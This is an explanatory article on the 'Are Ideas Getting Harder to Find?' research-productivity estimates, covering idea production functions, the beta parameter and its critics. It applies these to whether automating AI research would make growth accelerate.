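# "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" and the Research-Productivity Parameter in Arguments about AI and Growth

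## How research effort becomes growth, and when automation makes growth accelerate

If AI systems come to do research, technological progress might speed up once and then hold its new pace, or it might keep accelerating because each advance speeds up the next. To distinguish these outcomes, economists model technology as the output of research and ask how much a given amount of research adds as technology improves. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reported that across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort has risen substantially while growth per researcher has fallen sharply. The speed of that fall has since become central to arguments about AI, because it largely determines whether growth would keep accelerating if machines did the research.

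### Romer's equation and Jones's objection

The algebra starts from an idea production function, an equation that calculates a technology's growth from the research effort devoted to it and the level it has already reached. The technology level, A, is whatever the research improves, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a cornfield. For a whole economy, it can be total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Research effort, S, is either the number of researchers or research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire.

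The equation uses the total number of researchers, not the number per person, because any number of people can use an idea at once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. Once someone has written the code, a million workers can use it, whereas giving each of them a computer takes a million computers.

Paul Romer's 1990 model of growth, which won him a Nobel Prize in 2018, has the simplest version of the equation:

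growth rate of A = α × S

Here research productivity, the growth rate divided by research effort, is a constant, α. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, then 2,000 produce 4% a year for as long as they stay at work. A government that pays for a permanently larger research workforce therefore gets permanently faster growth.

But research workforces grow over time. If research effort grows by 4% a year, Romer's equation implies that economic growth of 2% a year will rise to 4% within eighteen years and to about 14% within fifty. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and later one of Bloom's co-authors, argued in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that this prediction is inconsistent with the record of the industrialised economies. The United States had under 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development in 1950 and nearly a million by 1987, but growth in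 income per person did not rise anywhere near fivefold.

### Letting research productivity fall

Jones kept the idea production function and dropped the assumption that research productivity is constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in the working-paper version of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, write the result as:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Research productivity is now α × A^(−β), so it falls as the technology level A rises if β is above zero. Each 1% increase in A lowers research productivity by β percent. If β is 1, doubling A halves research productivity, so the same team produces half the percentage growth it did before. If β is zero, the equation reduces to Romer's.

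A further parameter, λ, allows for researchers getting in each other's way. It enters as an exponent on research effort:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

If λ is 0.75, doubling the number of researchers raises output by about 68%, because some of them duplicate others' work. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results, partly because less talented researchers earn less, so measuring effort by spending already gives them less weight. Another reason is that economists disagree about the value, and Michael Kremer has considered values above 1. Bloom and colleagues also expect λ to be lower over short periods, since doubling a workforce within a year should cause more duplication than doubling it gradually. Automation could enlarge a research workforce very abruptly, so a λ that suits decades of gradual hiring may be too high for it.

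The literature often uses φ, which equals 1 − β, in place of β. The equation then gives the absolute increase in A, as α × S^λ × A^φ. This form helps distinguish absolute increases from percentage increases, which are often confused. If β is 0.2, then φ is 0.8. Because φ is above zero, past discoveries help today's researchers add more in absolute terms than their predecessors did with the same effort, but they still add a smaller percentage. Absolute increases get harder only when β exceeds 1.

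How, then, can growth stay steady for decades while research productivity falls? The product A^(−β) × S^λ has to stay constant. Its first factor shrinks at β times the growth rate of A, and its second grows at λ times the growth rate of S. The two cancel when:

growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of S / β

The constant α and the size of the research workforce have dropped out, so long-run growth depends on how fast the workforce grows. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Steady exponential progress needs a steadily growing research effort, and Jones traces that growth ultimately to population growth. With λ at 1 and β at 2, research effort that grows by 4% a year sustains growth of 2%.

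The ratio λ/β in this formula is called the returns to research effort, or r. It also affects the technology level, which is proportional to S^r on a steady growth path. An economy that permanently doubles its research effort therefore ends up with a technology level 2^r times as high as it would otherwise have had.

### Three ways to add researchers

Automation adds research effort, and whether growth accelerates depends on where the addition comes from and whether it continues.

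A one-off increase in research effort raises growth only temporarily. If a country with the numbers above (λ at 1, β at 2, research effort growing by 4% a year) doubles its researchers overnight and then expands the research workforce at the old 4%, growth jumps from 2% to 4%. But A then rises faster than before, which makes research productivity fall faster too, and growth drops back to 3% after about ten years and to 2.2% after forty. The technology level stays about 41% higher than it would have been. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, draws the same distinction for research policy, which in this kind of model changes the long-run level of income but changes growth only for a time. AI systems that did the work of a fixed number of extra researchers, and never became better or more numerous, would have this effect.

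However, a long series of one-off increases can look like permanent growth. Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only around 20% of US economic growth since 1950, and that the rest came from rising education, better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research. That share cannot rise forever, so he thinks growth could slow markedly.

Now suppose the research workforce starts to grow faster for some outside reason, perhaps because investors build more data centres each year than the year before and run more AI researchers in them. If research effort went from growing by 4% a year to growing by 10%, growth in technology would climb from 2% a year towards 5%, then hold steady for as long as research effort kept growing by 10%.

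The outcome changes when better technology itself enlarges the research workforce. The philosopher Toby Ord explains how this comes about with AI: the amount of AI labour is the computing power available multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI systems use it. If A is that efficiency and the hardware is fixed, then S = k × A for some constant k. Putting k × A in place of S in the idea production function gives:

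growth rate of A = α × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Growth now depends only on the technology level, A. If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth rises as A rises. If λ is smaller than β, growth falls as A rises but never reaches zero. If the two are equal, growth is constant, even without new people or machines. Since r is λ/β, the threshold is r = 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) derives the condition by the same substitution.

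It is more intuitive to think of this as a rate of return. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks how many times the supply of automated research labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If the answer is more than once, each round of research produces more than enough labour for the next round, which has to be bigger because ideas have become harder to find. If it is less than once, each round produces less labour than the next one needs.

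The result depends heavily on β. The table sets λ to 1 and uses two values of β from Bloom and colleagues, 0.2 for computer chips and 3.4 for the US economy, along with the borderline case between them. Neither value was measured for AI research.

| | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, r | 5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by | 1.74 | 1 | 0.19 |
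| Time for five doublings, if the first takes a year | 2.2 years | 5 years | about 960 years |

The multiplier is 2^(λ − β), which is 2^0.8 when β is 0.2 and 2^(−2.4) when β is 3.4. With the lower β, each doubling takes about 57% as long as the one before. With the higher β, each takes more than five times as long, so if the first doubling takes one year, the second takes over five years and the third about 28.

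In the left-hand column the doubling times shrink so fast that they add up to only about 2.35 years, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the equation makes A infinite by then. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this. Technologies have limits, and he points out that the equation also treats the feedback as continuous, whereas AI developers have to build and train each new system before it can contribute to the next. If each cycle takes some minimum time, A cannot reach infinity by any fixed date, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. Growth accelerates as long as r stays above 1, but Chan and colleagues add that r must eventually drop below 1 as AI runs into computational and physical limits, and nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

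The calculation also assumes that AI systems do all of the research. If some tasks still need people and the number of people is fixed, doubling the AI labour less than doubles research effort.

### The units of A

The substitution S = k × A also requires that doubling A doubles the research workforce, so A must be in units that multiply research labour one for one. Most measures of technology are not in such units, which affects how anyone can use a published value of β.

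The value of r depends on how the technology level, A, is measured, and Tadepalli notes that A has "no natural units". For chips, a β of 0.2 comes from counting all the transistors on a chip, and with λ at 1 it gives an r of 5. Counting only the transistors along one edge, roughly the square root of the total, halves A's percentage growth rate. Research productivity still falls at the same rate over time, so it falls twice as much for each percent increase in A. β therefore rises to 0.4 and r drops to 2.5, although nothing about chips or chip research has changed.

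The remedy is to add a parameter, η, that measures how strongly the technology feeds back into research. A 1% rise in A raises the supply of research labour by η percent. Growth then varies as A^(λη−β), and it accelerates when λη is larger than β. Changing the units of A multiplies η and β by the same factor, so it doesn't affect whether λη exceeds β. The familiar threshold of r = 1 applies when η is 1. Suppose λ is 1. With the table's β of 0.2 for chips, a 1% rise in chip density would have to add more than 0.2% to the research effort on chips for growth to accelerate. With its β of 3.4 for the US economy, a 1% rise in productivity would have to add more than 3.4% to the country's research effort.

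In AI, the efficiency of running a finished system is the measure that fits best. If a system of given ability needs half as much computation, the same hardware can run twice as many copies. Training efficiency, meaning how little computation it takes to build a system of given ability, fits less well. With fixed hardware, gains in training efficiency give a developer better systems rather than more of them, so Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, an assumption they call "potentially questionable". Ord thinks that a model in which A stands for efficiency alone describes a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He regards this as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also spend their research time making their successors more intelligent.

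## What Bloom and co-authors measured in chips, crops, medicine and firms

Estimating β requires data on how fast a technology improved and how much research went into it. Bloom and colleagues collected these data for computer chips, four crops, medicine, several hundred firms and the US economy as a whole. In each case they divided a measure of progress by a measure of research effort. If this ratio falls over the decades, ideas are getting harder to find, and Romer's assumption of constant research productivity does not hold.

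### Why they studied single products and divided spending by wages

Economists already knew that the US research workforce had grown enormously without raising the country's growth rate. Peter Howitt, Pietro Peretto and others had proposed an explanation that doesn't assume ideas get harder to find. Suppose an economy has ten products, each with 100 researchers and each improving by 2% a year. If it later has twenty such products, the research workforce has doubled but growth is still 2%. Research productivity for the whole economy has halved, even though each product is as easy to improve as before. Economists can't rule this out using national statistics, so Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity for individual products, where these models predict it stays constant.

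Most records of research are in dollars, so Bloom and co-authors measure research effort by dividing spending by the wage of skilled workers, which they take to be the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If they corrected spending only for inflation, a laboratory that employed the same 100 people for forty years, while their pay rose 2% a year faster than prices, would seem to have more than doubled its research. Their measure also includes money spent on equipment, counted as the number of researchers it could have paid for.

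### Chips

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, or 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years.

Bloom and co-authors hold output growth at 35% throughout, so the fall they find in research productivity depends entirely on how they count research. They started from the research budgets of more than 35 multinational companies and, because many of these also made products other than chips, used patents to estimate how much of each budget to include. Their narrow count multiplies every company's budget by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and gives an 8-fold fall. Broader counts include everything that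 specialists such as Intel and Fairchild spent, and use patent shares only for conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba. These give falls of 18-fold or 26-fold, depending on how much weight the conglomerates get. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel was three years old in 1971, so that figure largely reflects the growth of one company and is a worse guide than the industry-wide counts.

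An undercount of early research would exaggerate the decline, so Bloom and co-authors took care to include older firms that later shrank or disappeared. They also tried a different measure of output, total factor productivity in chip manufacturing from 1975 to 2011. On this measure, research productivity fell 5-fold with the narrow count of research and 11-fold with the broad one, or 7-fold and 13-fold when research by chip-equipment companies is included. Those companies belong to a separate industry, but if their prices do not capture the full value of their machines, some of the benefit of their research will appear in the chip makers' productivity.

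### Crops

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat by the growth of average US yield per acre planted. They preferred this to yield per farmer because the research they could measure is biological and chemical, whereas output per farmer also depends on tractors and other machinery. Yields of all four crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015.

They counted research effort in two ways. The first includes only work on more productive seeds, such as hybrids and genetically modified varieties. The second adds crop protection, including pesticides. The choice matters a great deal, as the changes between 1969 and 2009 show:

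| Crop | Research counted | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Seeds only | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold |
| Corn | Seeds and protection | 5.3-fold | Fell 12-fold |
| Soybeans | Seeds only | 23-fold | Fell 19-fold |
| Soybeans | Seeds and protection | 7.3-fold | Fell 5.8-fold |
| Wheat | Seeds only | 6.1-fold | Fell 12-fold |
| Wheat | Seeds and protection | 2.0-fold | Fell 3.8-fold |
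| Cotton | Seeds only | 11-fold | Fell 3.8-fold |
| Cotton | Seeds and protection | 1.7-fold | Rose about 1.7-fold |

Corn has the steepest fall in research productivity because its yield growth also slowed by more than half over the period. Cotton's yield growth nearly tripled, which, on the broader count of research, more than offset the increase in research.

The broader count rests on weaker data. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) explain in *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that no direct figures exist for how companies divided their crop-protection research among crops. They averaged three indirect indicators, including pesticide sales, and interpolated between the years for which they had data. The cotton exception may be real, but it depends on this estimate.

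Bloom and colleagues also doubt that the results can be explained by farmers moving to poorer land, which would have lowered yields. They point out that the acreage of some crops shrank, and argue that land quality would have had to deteriorate exponentially, at an implausible rate. The decline also appears in data for individual states.

### Medicine

The simplest medical measure is the number of new molecular entities, meaning drugs that are not versions of existing ones, that the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. That number has shown very little trend since 1970, while the pharmaceutical industry's research effort rose 9-fold over the same period. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but a run of approvals reduced the decline to 5-fold by 2014. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that the count gives breakthroughs and minor additions equal weight and combines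 drugs for many unrelated diseases.

They therefore put more weight on years of life saved from particular diseases. They multiply the share of deaths a disease causes by the remaining life expectancy of the people at risk and by the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. For example, if a disease causes a quarter of deaths among people who can expect to live another 20 years, a 4% fall in its death rate adds 0.25 × 20 × 0.04 = 0.2 years to the average life.

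Data on research spending by disease are hard to obtain, so Bloom and co-authors instead counted scientific publications on each disease in PubMed, a database of medical literature. A narrower count includes only publications on clinical trials. The results cover about 30 years for cancer and 45 years for heart disease.

| Disease | Fall in years saved per publication | Fall in years saved per clinical trial |
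|---|---|---|
| Cancer, all types | 1.2-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 8.2-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 5.3-fold | 25-fold |

The figure of 1.2 for all cancers is only the net change. Research productivity rose until the mid-1980s, then fell steeply and ended slightly below where it began. Progress in a field can evidently get easier for a long time, and a study that stopped in 1985 would have reached the opposite conclusion. Publications are also a loose proxy for research effort, since scientists may write more papers about the same amount of work.

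### Firms

Chips, crops and diseases might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also used Compustat, a database of companies listed on stock exchanges. They began with 15,128 firms that had reported research spending since 1980. Few of these firms record anything as concrete as transistor density, so they measured growth in each firm's sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker, averaged over each decade.

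Their baseline sample includes a firm only if it has at least three years of growth figures in a decade, appears in two consecutive decades, and grew in both. Dropping decades in which a firm shrank avoids negative research productivity, which makes no sense in the model. But it also removes many cases in which research failed to produce growth. The authors relax several of these rules in other tests.

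Among the 469 firms with three decades of sales data, research effort rose 3.8-fold and research productivity fell 9.2-fold, or 11.1% a year. Among the 149 firms with four decades of data, research productivity fell 40-fold. Using employment instead of sales, it fell 18-fold over three decades and 32-fold over four. Research productivity rose at about 12% of the 469 firms and stayed roughly constant at another 4%.

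These figures are weaker evidence about ideas than the chip or crop data. Sales depend on marketing, competition and the state of the economy as well as on research, and a young company's sales growth tends to slow as it matures. In the three-decade sample, slower sales growth accounts for a factor of about 2.4 in the 9.2-fold decline in research productivity.

Confidential data from the US Census Bureau address some of the other weaknesses. They come from mandatory surveys instead of company accounts, and cover about 1,300 manufacturers, including private companies and the American subsidiaries of foreign ones. Research productivity fell by 7.8% a year in this sample. The surveys also record how many scientists and engineers each firm employs in research, and research productivity still fell steeply when Bloom and co-authors used that count instead of dividing spending by a wage.

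### The US economy, and β in each case

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measure progress as growth in total factor productivity, and effort as investment in intellectual property products, again divided by the skilled wage. They calculate that since the 1930s research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen about 41-fold. The rise in effort accounts for most of that fall, and slower growth in total factor productivity accounts for the remaining factor of a little under 2.

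American companies also use ideas from abroad, so US research alone may be the wrong input. Bloom and colleagues report that the decline would be about as large or larger under broader measures that include researchers in other rich countries, China and Russia.

Bloom and co-authors calculate β by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth of the technology. The table gives their main results, with λ set to 1.

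| Case | Period | Annual change in research productivity | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.1% | 14 | 3.1 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
| Productivity of chip manufacturing | 1975–2011 | −5.6% | 12 | 0.4 |
| Corn, seeds only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn, seeds and protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 11 | 4.5 |
| Soybeans, seeds only | 1969–2009 | −7.3% | 9 | 6.3 |
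| Soybeans, seeds and protection | 1969–2009 | −4.4% | 16 | 3.8 |
| Wheat, seeds only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 11 | 6.8 |
| Wheat, seeds and protection | 1969–2009 | −3.3% | 21 | 3.7 |
| Cotton, seeds only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, seeds and protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | Rising | Negative |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | 20 | None |
| Sales of listed firms | Three decades | −11.1% | 6 | 1.1 |

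The 2017 working paper put β for the US economy at 3.4, the value used earlier to illustrate how growth responds to automation. Using the published estimate of 3.1 instead raises r, the returns to research effort, only from 0.29 to 0.32.

Chips have the lowest β in the table apart from the cotton exception, even though their research productivity fell faster than the economy's, because β measures the fall per unit of progress rather than per year. Research productivity for chips fell by 6.8% a year while chip density grew by 35% a year, so β is 6.8 divided by 35, or about 0.2. Density doubled nearly 22 times between 1971 and 2014, and each doubling required about 15% more research effort than the one before. Productivity in the US economy takes about forty years to double, and with a β of 3.1, each doubling means that maintaining the same growth rate takes more than eight times as much research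 effort.

Bloom and colleagues suggest that the low β also explains why companies expanded chip research so quickly. Companies have reason to add research effort when it still produces a lot of progress, and the faster progress then makes research productivity fall faster. The annual rate of decline in research productivity is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to make progress in a field.

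Bloom and co-authors cannot calculate β for medicine because they measure its output in absolute numbers, not as a percentage growth rate. They count years of life saved because life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady number of years per decade, not exponentially, and they count new drugs rather than the percentage increase in the stock of drugs. The decline in medicine is still a strong result because a given research effort came to yield less even in absolute terms.

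### How far the results depend on the assumptions

As more Americans went to college, the average graduate may have become less exceptional. If so, the pay of an equally talented researcher rose faster than the skilled wage used in the paper, which therefore overstates both the growth of research effort and the fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues reran the calculations with wages growing one percentage point a year faster, which reduces every annual decline by one point. β for the economy drops from 3.1 to 2.5, and for corn from 7.2 to 6.4 on the narrow count and from 4.5 to 3.8 on the broad one. For chips it stays at 0.2. Dividing research spending by GDP per person instead of the skilled wage gives 2.6 for the economy and values similar to these in the other cases.

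Another assumption is that λ equals 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that with λ at 3/4, Bloom and colleagues' β for the economy falls from 3.1 to 2.4. But r, which is λ divided by β, barely changes, falling from 0.32 to 0.31. For chips r does not change at all, because when growth is constant, r equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, whatever λ is. For chips that is 35 divided by 6.8, or about 5. Anyone asking whether automation would make growth accelerate can therefore rely on r more than on β. However, *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cautions that the 0.32 is reliable only if λ is well above zero, which the data for the US economy do not establish.

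Growth that the statistics miss, such as improvements in quality, would have to be very large to explain the measured fall in research productivity. Bloom and colleagues point out that research effort in their cases typically doubles every 10 to 15 years, so true growth would have had to double just as often for research productivity to stay constant. If the US economy's productivity had grown by 2% a year in the 1930s, a 23-fold rise in effort at constant research productivity would imply growth of 46% a year now. If the statistics had always missed a percentage point of growth, that would explain very little of the gap.

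The authors leave out some inputs, such as ideas that spill over from other fields. They treat research productivity as a residual, so it includes the effects of anything they don't measure. If fewer useful ideas are arriving from other fields, for example, they count that as part of the decline and not as an error. Leaving out inputs would overstate the decline only if those inputs had grown more slowly than the research the authors counted.

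### Germany and China

All of this evidence is American or centres on American companies. The economists Philipp Böing and Paul Hünermund repeated the firm-level analysis for Germany and China, the largest research spenders in Europe and Asia. In *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (2020), they used three decades of data and found that research productivity was falling in both countries. In *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (2023), they estimated that it fell by 5.2% a year in Germany, halving in 13 years, and by 23.8% a year in China, halving in three.

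The German rate of decline is close to the one for the US economy. The Chinese rate implies that research productivity falls roughly tenfold per decade, which seems too fast to reflect only the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Part of the fall may come from researchers duplicating each other's work as their numbers grow quickly. The replication is therefore better evidence that research productivity is falling, as in the American results, than of how fast it is falling.

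## Does the measured decline show that ideas are harder to find?

Few critics dispute that research effort has grown much faster than its results. Clancy (2023), in *Are ideas getting harder to find? A short review of the evidence*, found considerable consensus that steady percentage improvement in a technology has taken ever more research. The disagreement is over the cause. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, points out that Bloom and colleagues mainly show that research now yields less growth, which is a different claim from ideas being harder to find. Economists who think ideas are harder to find usually argue either that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries or that today's scientists have to learn more before they can add anything. Others blame funding agencies and universities, or markets that fail to put inventions to use.

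The cause of the decline matters for forecasts about AI. If each discovery is inherently harder than the last, AI will face the same difficulty as people, but if research productivity fell because the average human researcher became less able, that problem won't affect AI.

### Percentages or bushels

Romer's model predicts constant percentage growth from constant research effort, and Bloom and colleagues treat any shortfall from that as a decline in research productivity. In *Should-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) agreed that growth was getting harder by this standard but was unsure that it was the right benchmark.

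Clancy illustrates the disagreement with corn. Between 1980 and 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant, and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year, from roughly 100 to 150. The annual growth rate therefore slowed from 1.5% to 1.0%. Progress appears to have become harder if it is measured in percentage growth, but not if it is measured in bushels.

In the idea production function, the absolute gain from constant research effort is proportional to A^(1−β), so it stays constant only if β is exactly 1. The corn figures fit a β of 1, because yields rose by half while the growth rate fell by a third, and 1.5^(−1) is two-thirds. Critics who are satisfied with a steady gain in bushels therefore accept a β of 1, not zero, but don't describe it as ideas getting harder to find. Measuring progress by absolute gains instead of growth rates doesn't change β.

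Bloom and colleagues largely accept the point. As the blog Nintil notes, they concede that the paper could have been called "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They use percentages because standard growth models need exponential improvement in technology to produce exponential growth in income. Whether absolute gains are constant can also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If the number of transistors on a chip rises by the same amount each year, the number along one edge rises by less and less, whereas both can grow at steady percentage rates.

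Most of the original cases show a decline even by the more lenient standard, because their β is above 1. For corn, β is 4.5 using the broader count of research, and the absolute gain in yield per unit of effort fell about 7-fold between 1969 and 2009. Clancy's example gives a lower β for corn because it uses total agricultural research, which barely grew, while Bloom and co-authors count research aimed at corn, which grew at least 5-fold. For the US economy, β is 3.1, and the absolute gain per unit of effort has fallen about 12-fold since the 1930s. Chips show a decline only by the stricter standard, since the absolute gain per researcher rose more than 100,000-fold.

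Alexey Guzey and Eirik Rischel object to tracking single technologies at all. In Clancy's summary, they argue that progress comes mostly from new kinds of technology, as when people invent cars instead of breeding faster horses. But measures based on years of life saved, company sales and economy-wide productivity would all include the benefits of new kinds of technology, and research productivity fell on those measures too.

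A β of 1 is also the borderline case for automated research, so even a critic who sees nothing wrong with the corn figures should not expect automation to accelerate growth in a field like corn.

### Less able researchers

If new researchers are less able than existing ones, research effort grows more slowly than the number of researchers. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2024) estimates the size of this effect in the United States. It counts graduates in scientific, engineering and related jobs as researchers if they say that research or development is their main activity, and uses census data to extend the series back to 1960. Between 1960 and 2017, the number of researchers grew more than sixfold, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. The share of graduates who did research fell, so the profession grew because far more people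 went to college.

Nobody recorded how able these researchers were, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from their pay, using a model in which people decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research. Researchers who left for other work had been earning about 8% less than those who stayed, while graduates who moved into research had been earning about 20% more than their colleagues who didn't. This suggests that people who might choose either research or other work are less able than the average researcher. Pay among graduates has also become more unequal since 1960, as one would expect if colleges had admitted more students of lower ability. Fitting the model to these patterns, Ekerdt and Wu conclude that average researcher ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, almost entirely because college expanded. In the appendix to the version forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*,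 they extend the period to 2021 and estimate a fall of 53%.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that all of the extra inequality in graduates' pay comes from differences in ability. If employers instead began to pay more for the same talent, the estimate is too high. The authors report that it is particularly sensitive to the evidence on pay inequality. Other evidence gives the estimate some support. Their model implies that graduates' pay advantage would have been 32% larger had graduates' ability not fallen, close to an earlier estimate of around 30%. Scores on an aptitude test also fell between two generations of American scientists and engineers, but not among other workers.

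Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by the average wage, and they thought that using spending already allowed for differences in talent. Suppose, however, that the number of researchers doubles while their average ability halves, and employers pay the same as before for each unit of ability. Total spending and total ability stay the same, but the average wage halves, so measured research effort doubles. Ekerdt and Wu argue that spending should instead be divided by the price of a unit of ability, which nobody can calculate from average pay without knowing average ability.

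A constant error in the level of ability would not affect β. If every researcher since 1960 had been half as able as the count assumes, the constant α would absorb the difference. What matters is the rate at which ability changes, which enters the formula like this when growth is steady:

β = (growth in number of researchers + growth in average ability) / growth rate of A

Ekerdt and Wu put growth in the number of researchers at 2.6% a year and use 1.5% as a representative rate of productivity growth, which gives a β of 1.72. A 49% fall in ability over 57 years is a compound decline of about 1.2% a year, and including it lowers β to 0.93. The first row of the table shows their result, and the other rows subtract the same 1.2 points from the annual declines that Bloom and colleagues measured. This is slightly more than the one point Bloom and colleagues used in their own test of faster wage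 growth. Subtracting it there assumes that ability fell equally fast in the chip industry and in the decades before 1960.

| Case | β before | β after | r before | r after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, Ekerdt and Wu's example | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 1.08 |
| US economy, Bloom and colleagues | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Chip density, Bloom and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 6 |

In the first row, the correction raises r to just above the threshold of 1. If productivity grew by 1.2% a year instead of 1.5%, the corrected r would be about 0.86. In the second row, r remains well below 1 after the correction. That row starts from a higher β, partly because Bloom and colleagues also count the slowdown in productivity growth since the 1930s as a fall in research productivity.

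The corrected values are the better guide for AI. Ekerdt and Wu call the decline in researchers' ability transitional because it stops once research no longer takes a growing share of the workforce. A developer who runs a million copies of one AI system avoids this decline because every copy is equally able. But identical copies may be more likely than people to pursue the same ideas, which would lower λ and offset some of the gain.

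### Research that pays off years later

Bloom and colleagues compare each period's growth with the research done in that same period. Alston and Pardey (2022) consider this a weakness in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*. Drawing on agriculture, where the data are comparatively rich, they argue that research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years but also loses value with time. For instance, a wheat variety that resists a fungus may take years to breed and reach farmers, and then lose its resistance when the fungus evolves. They question, on conceptual and empirical grounds, whether productivity growth has slowed because researchers have become less productive.

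How much delays distort β depends on how steadily research effort has grown. Suppose results take twenty years to arrive and effort has always grown by 4% a year. The effort that produced any given year's growth was then less than half of that year's effort. Measured research productivity is therefore too low in every year, but it still falls at the correct rate, so β is unaffected. Delays do distort β when effort starts growing faster. If effort is flat for decades and then grows tenfold within ten years, none of the new work will have produced results by the end of that decade, and measured research productivity will fall tenfold even if ideas are as easy to find as before. This is a serious possibility for corn and soybean seeds, where research effort grew 23-fold in forty years. It is less of a concern for the US economy, where Bloom and colleagues track a rise in effort that lasted some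 eighty years.

Loss of old knowledge, or depreciation, works differently. If yields would fall by 2% a year without new research, then when yield growth slows from 3% to 1%, the contribution of research falls from 5% to 3%, which is much less than the threefold fall in yield growth. Depreciation can therefore explain some of the decline in measured research productivity that comes from slower growth, but none of the decline that comes from more research. For corn seeds, it would shrink only the factor of about 2.3 that comes from slower growth, and the much larger rise in effort would remain. Clancy adds that a changing climate and heavier pest burdens do not easily account for the slowdown in American agriculture.

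Neither correction includes a new estimate of β. In a forecast about automated research, delays slow the acceleration without changing the threshold for it, as does the time developers need to build and train each new AI system. Delays would affect software that a developer can install the same week far less than a crop variety or a drug.

### Ideas that nobody uses

Farmers could also ignore good new seeds. Yields would then stagnate even though research was going well, and someone studying yields would conclude that ideas had become harder to find. Teresa Fort and colleagues argue in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025) that something similar has happened across the American economy. They use census data on US firms linked to patent records to compare research spending with inventions rather than with growth.

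According to an article in Asterisk, Fort and colleagues found that the average firm's patents per research dollar had risen by 50% since 1977. The ratio varies too much for them to be sure it rose, but it has clearly not collapsed. Breakthrough patents per research dollar have tripled. A patent counts as a breakthrough if its text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones. The telephone and the typewriter both qualify under this method. But the average patent's stock-market value, measured by how much a firm's share price moves when it receives the patent, has fallen. Firms seem to be inventing as much as ever but earning less from their inventions.

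Patents per researcher measure absolute gains, not percentage growth. If the technology level is simply the stock of patented ideas, a constant number of patents per researcher corresponds to a β of 1, as the steady bushels of corn did. In Romer's model, where β is zero, the same researchers would have to produce more patents every year, in proportion to all the ideas already found. A steady ratio therefore counts against values like 3.1 for the production of ideas, but it doesn't show that research productivity in the percentage sense has stayed constant. The tripling of breakthrough patents is stronger evidence because it suggests a β below 1.

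The answer depends on whether a patent represents the same amount of knowledge in every decade. Firms also take out patents to block rivals or bargain with them, so the number of patents can rise without an increase in discoveries. The breakthrough measure helps exclude trivial patents, but it may favour patents filed at the start of a fast-growing field, since many later patents will resemble them simply because the field grew.

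Patents from the same office give a less encouraging picture when sorted by inventor. Ekerdt and Wu compared people who received their first patent in the 2010s with those who started in the 1980s, using patents from the first ten years of each career and adjusting for grant year. The later group's citations were about 43% lower, and it produced fewer breakthroughs. Less experience and the growing amount that inventors have to learn could each explain some of the gap. Both results can be true if firms get more patents for their money while each inventor contributes less.

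Measures of science also suggest a decline, which slow market adoption cannot explain. Clancy reports that discoveries less than twenty years old won nearly 90% of science Nobel Prizes before the 1970s and win only about half today. Scientific papers and patents also increasingly cite older research. Slow adoption is a poor explanation for chips, one of the original cases, because makers of leading chips put denser designs into production themselves. It is more plausible for the cases based on company sales and the whole economy. Asterisk cites work by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity has grown as fast as before while less productive firms have gained market share.

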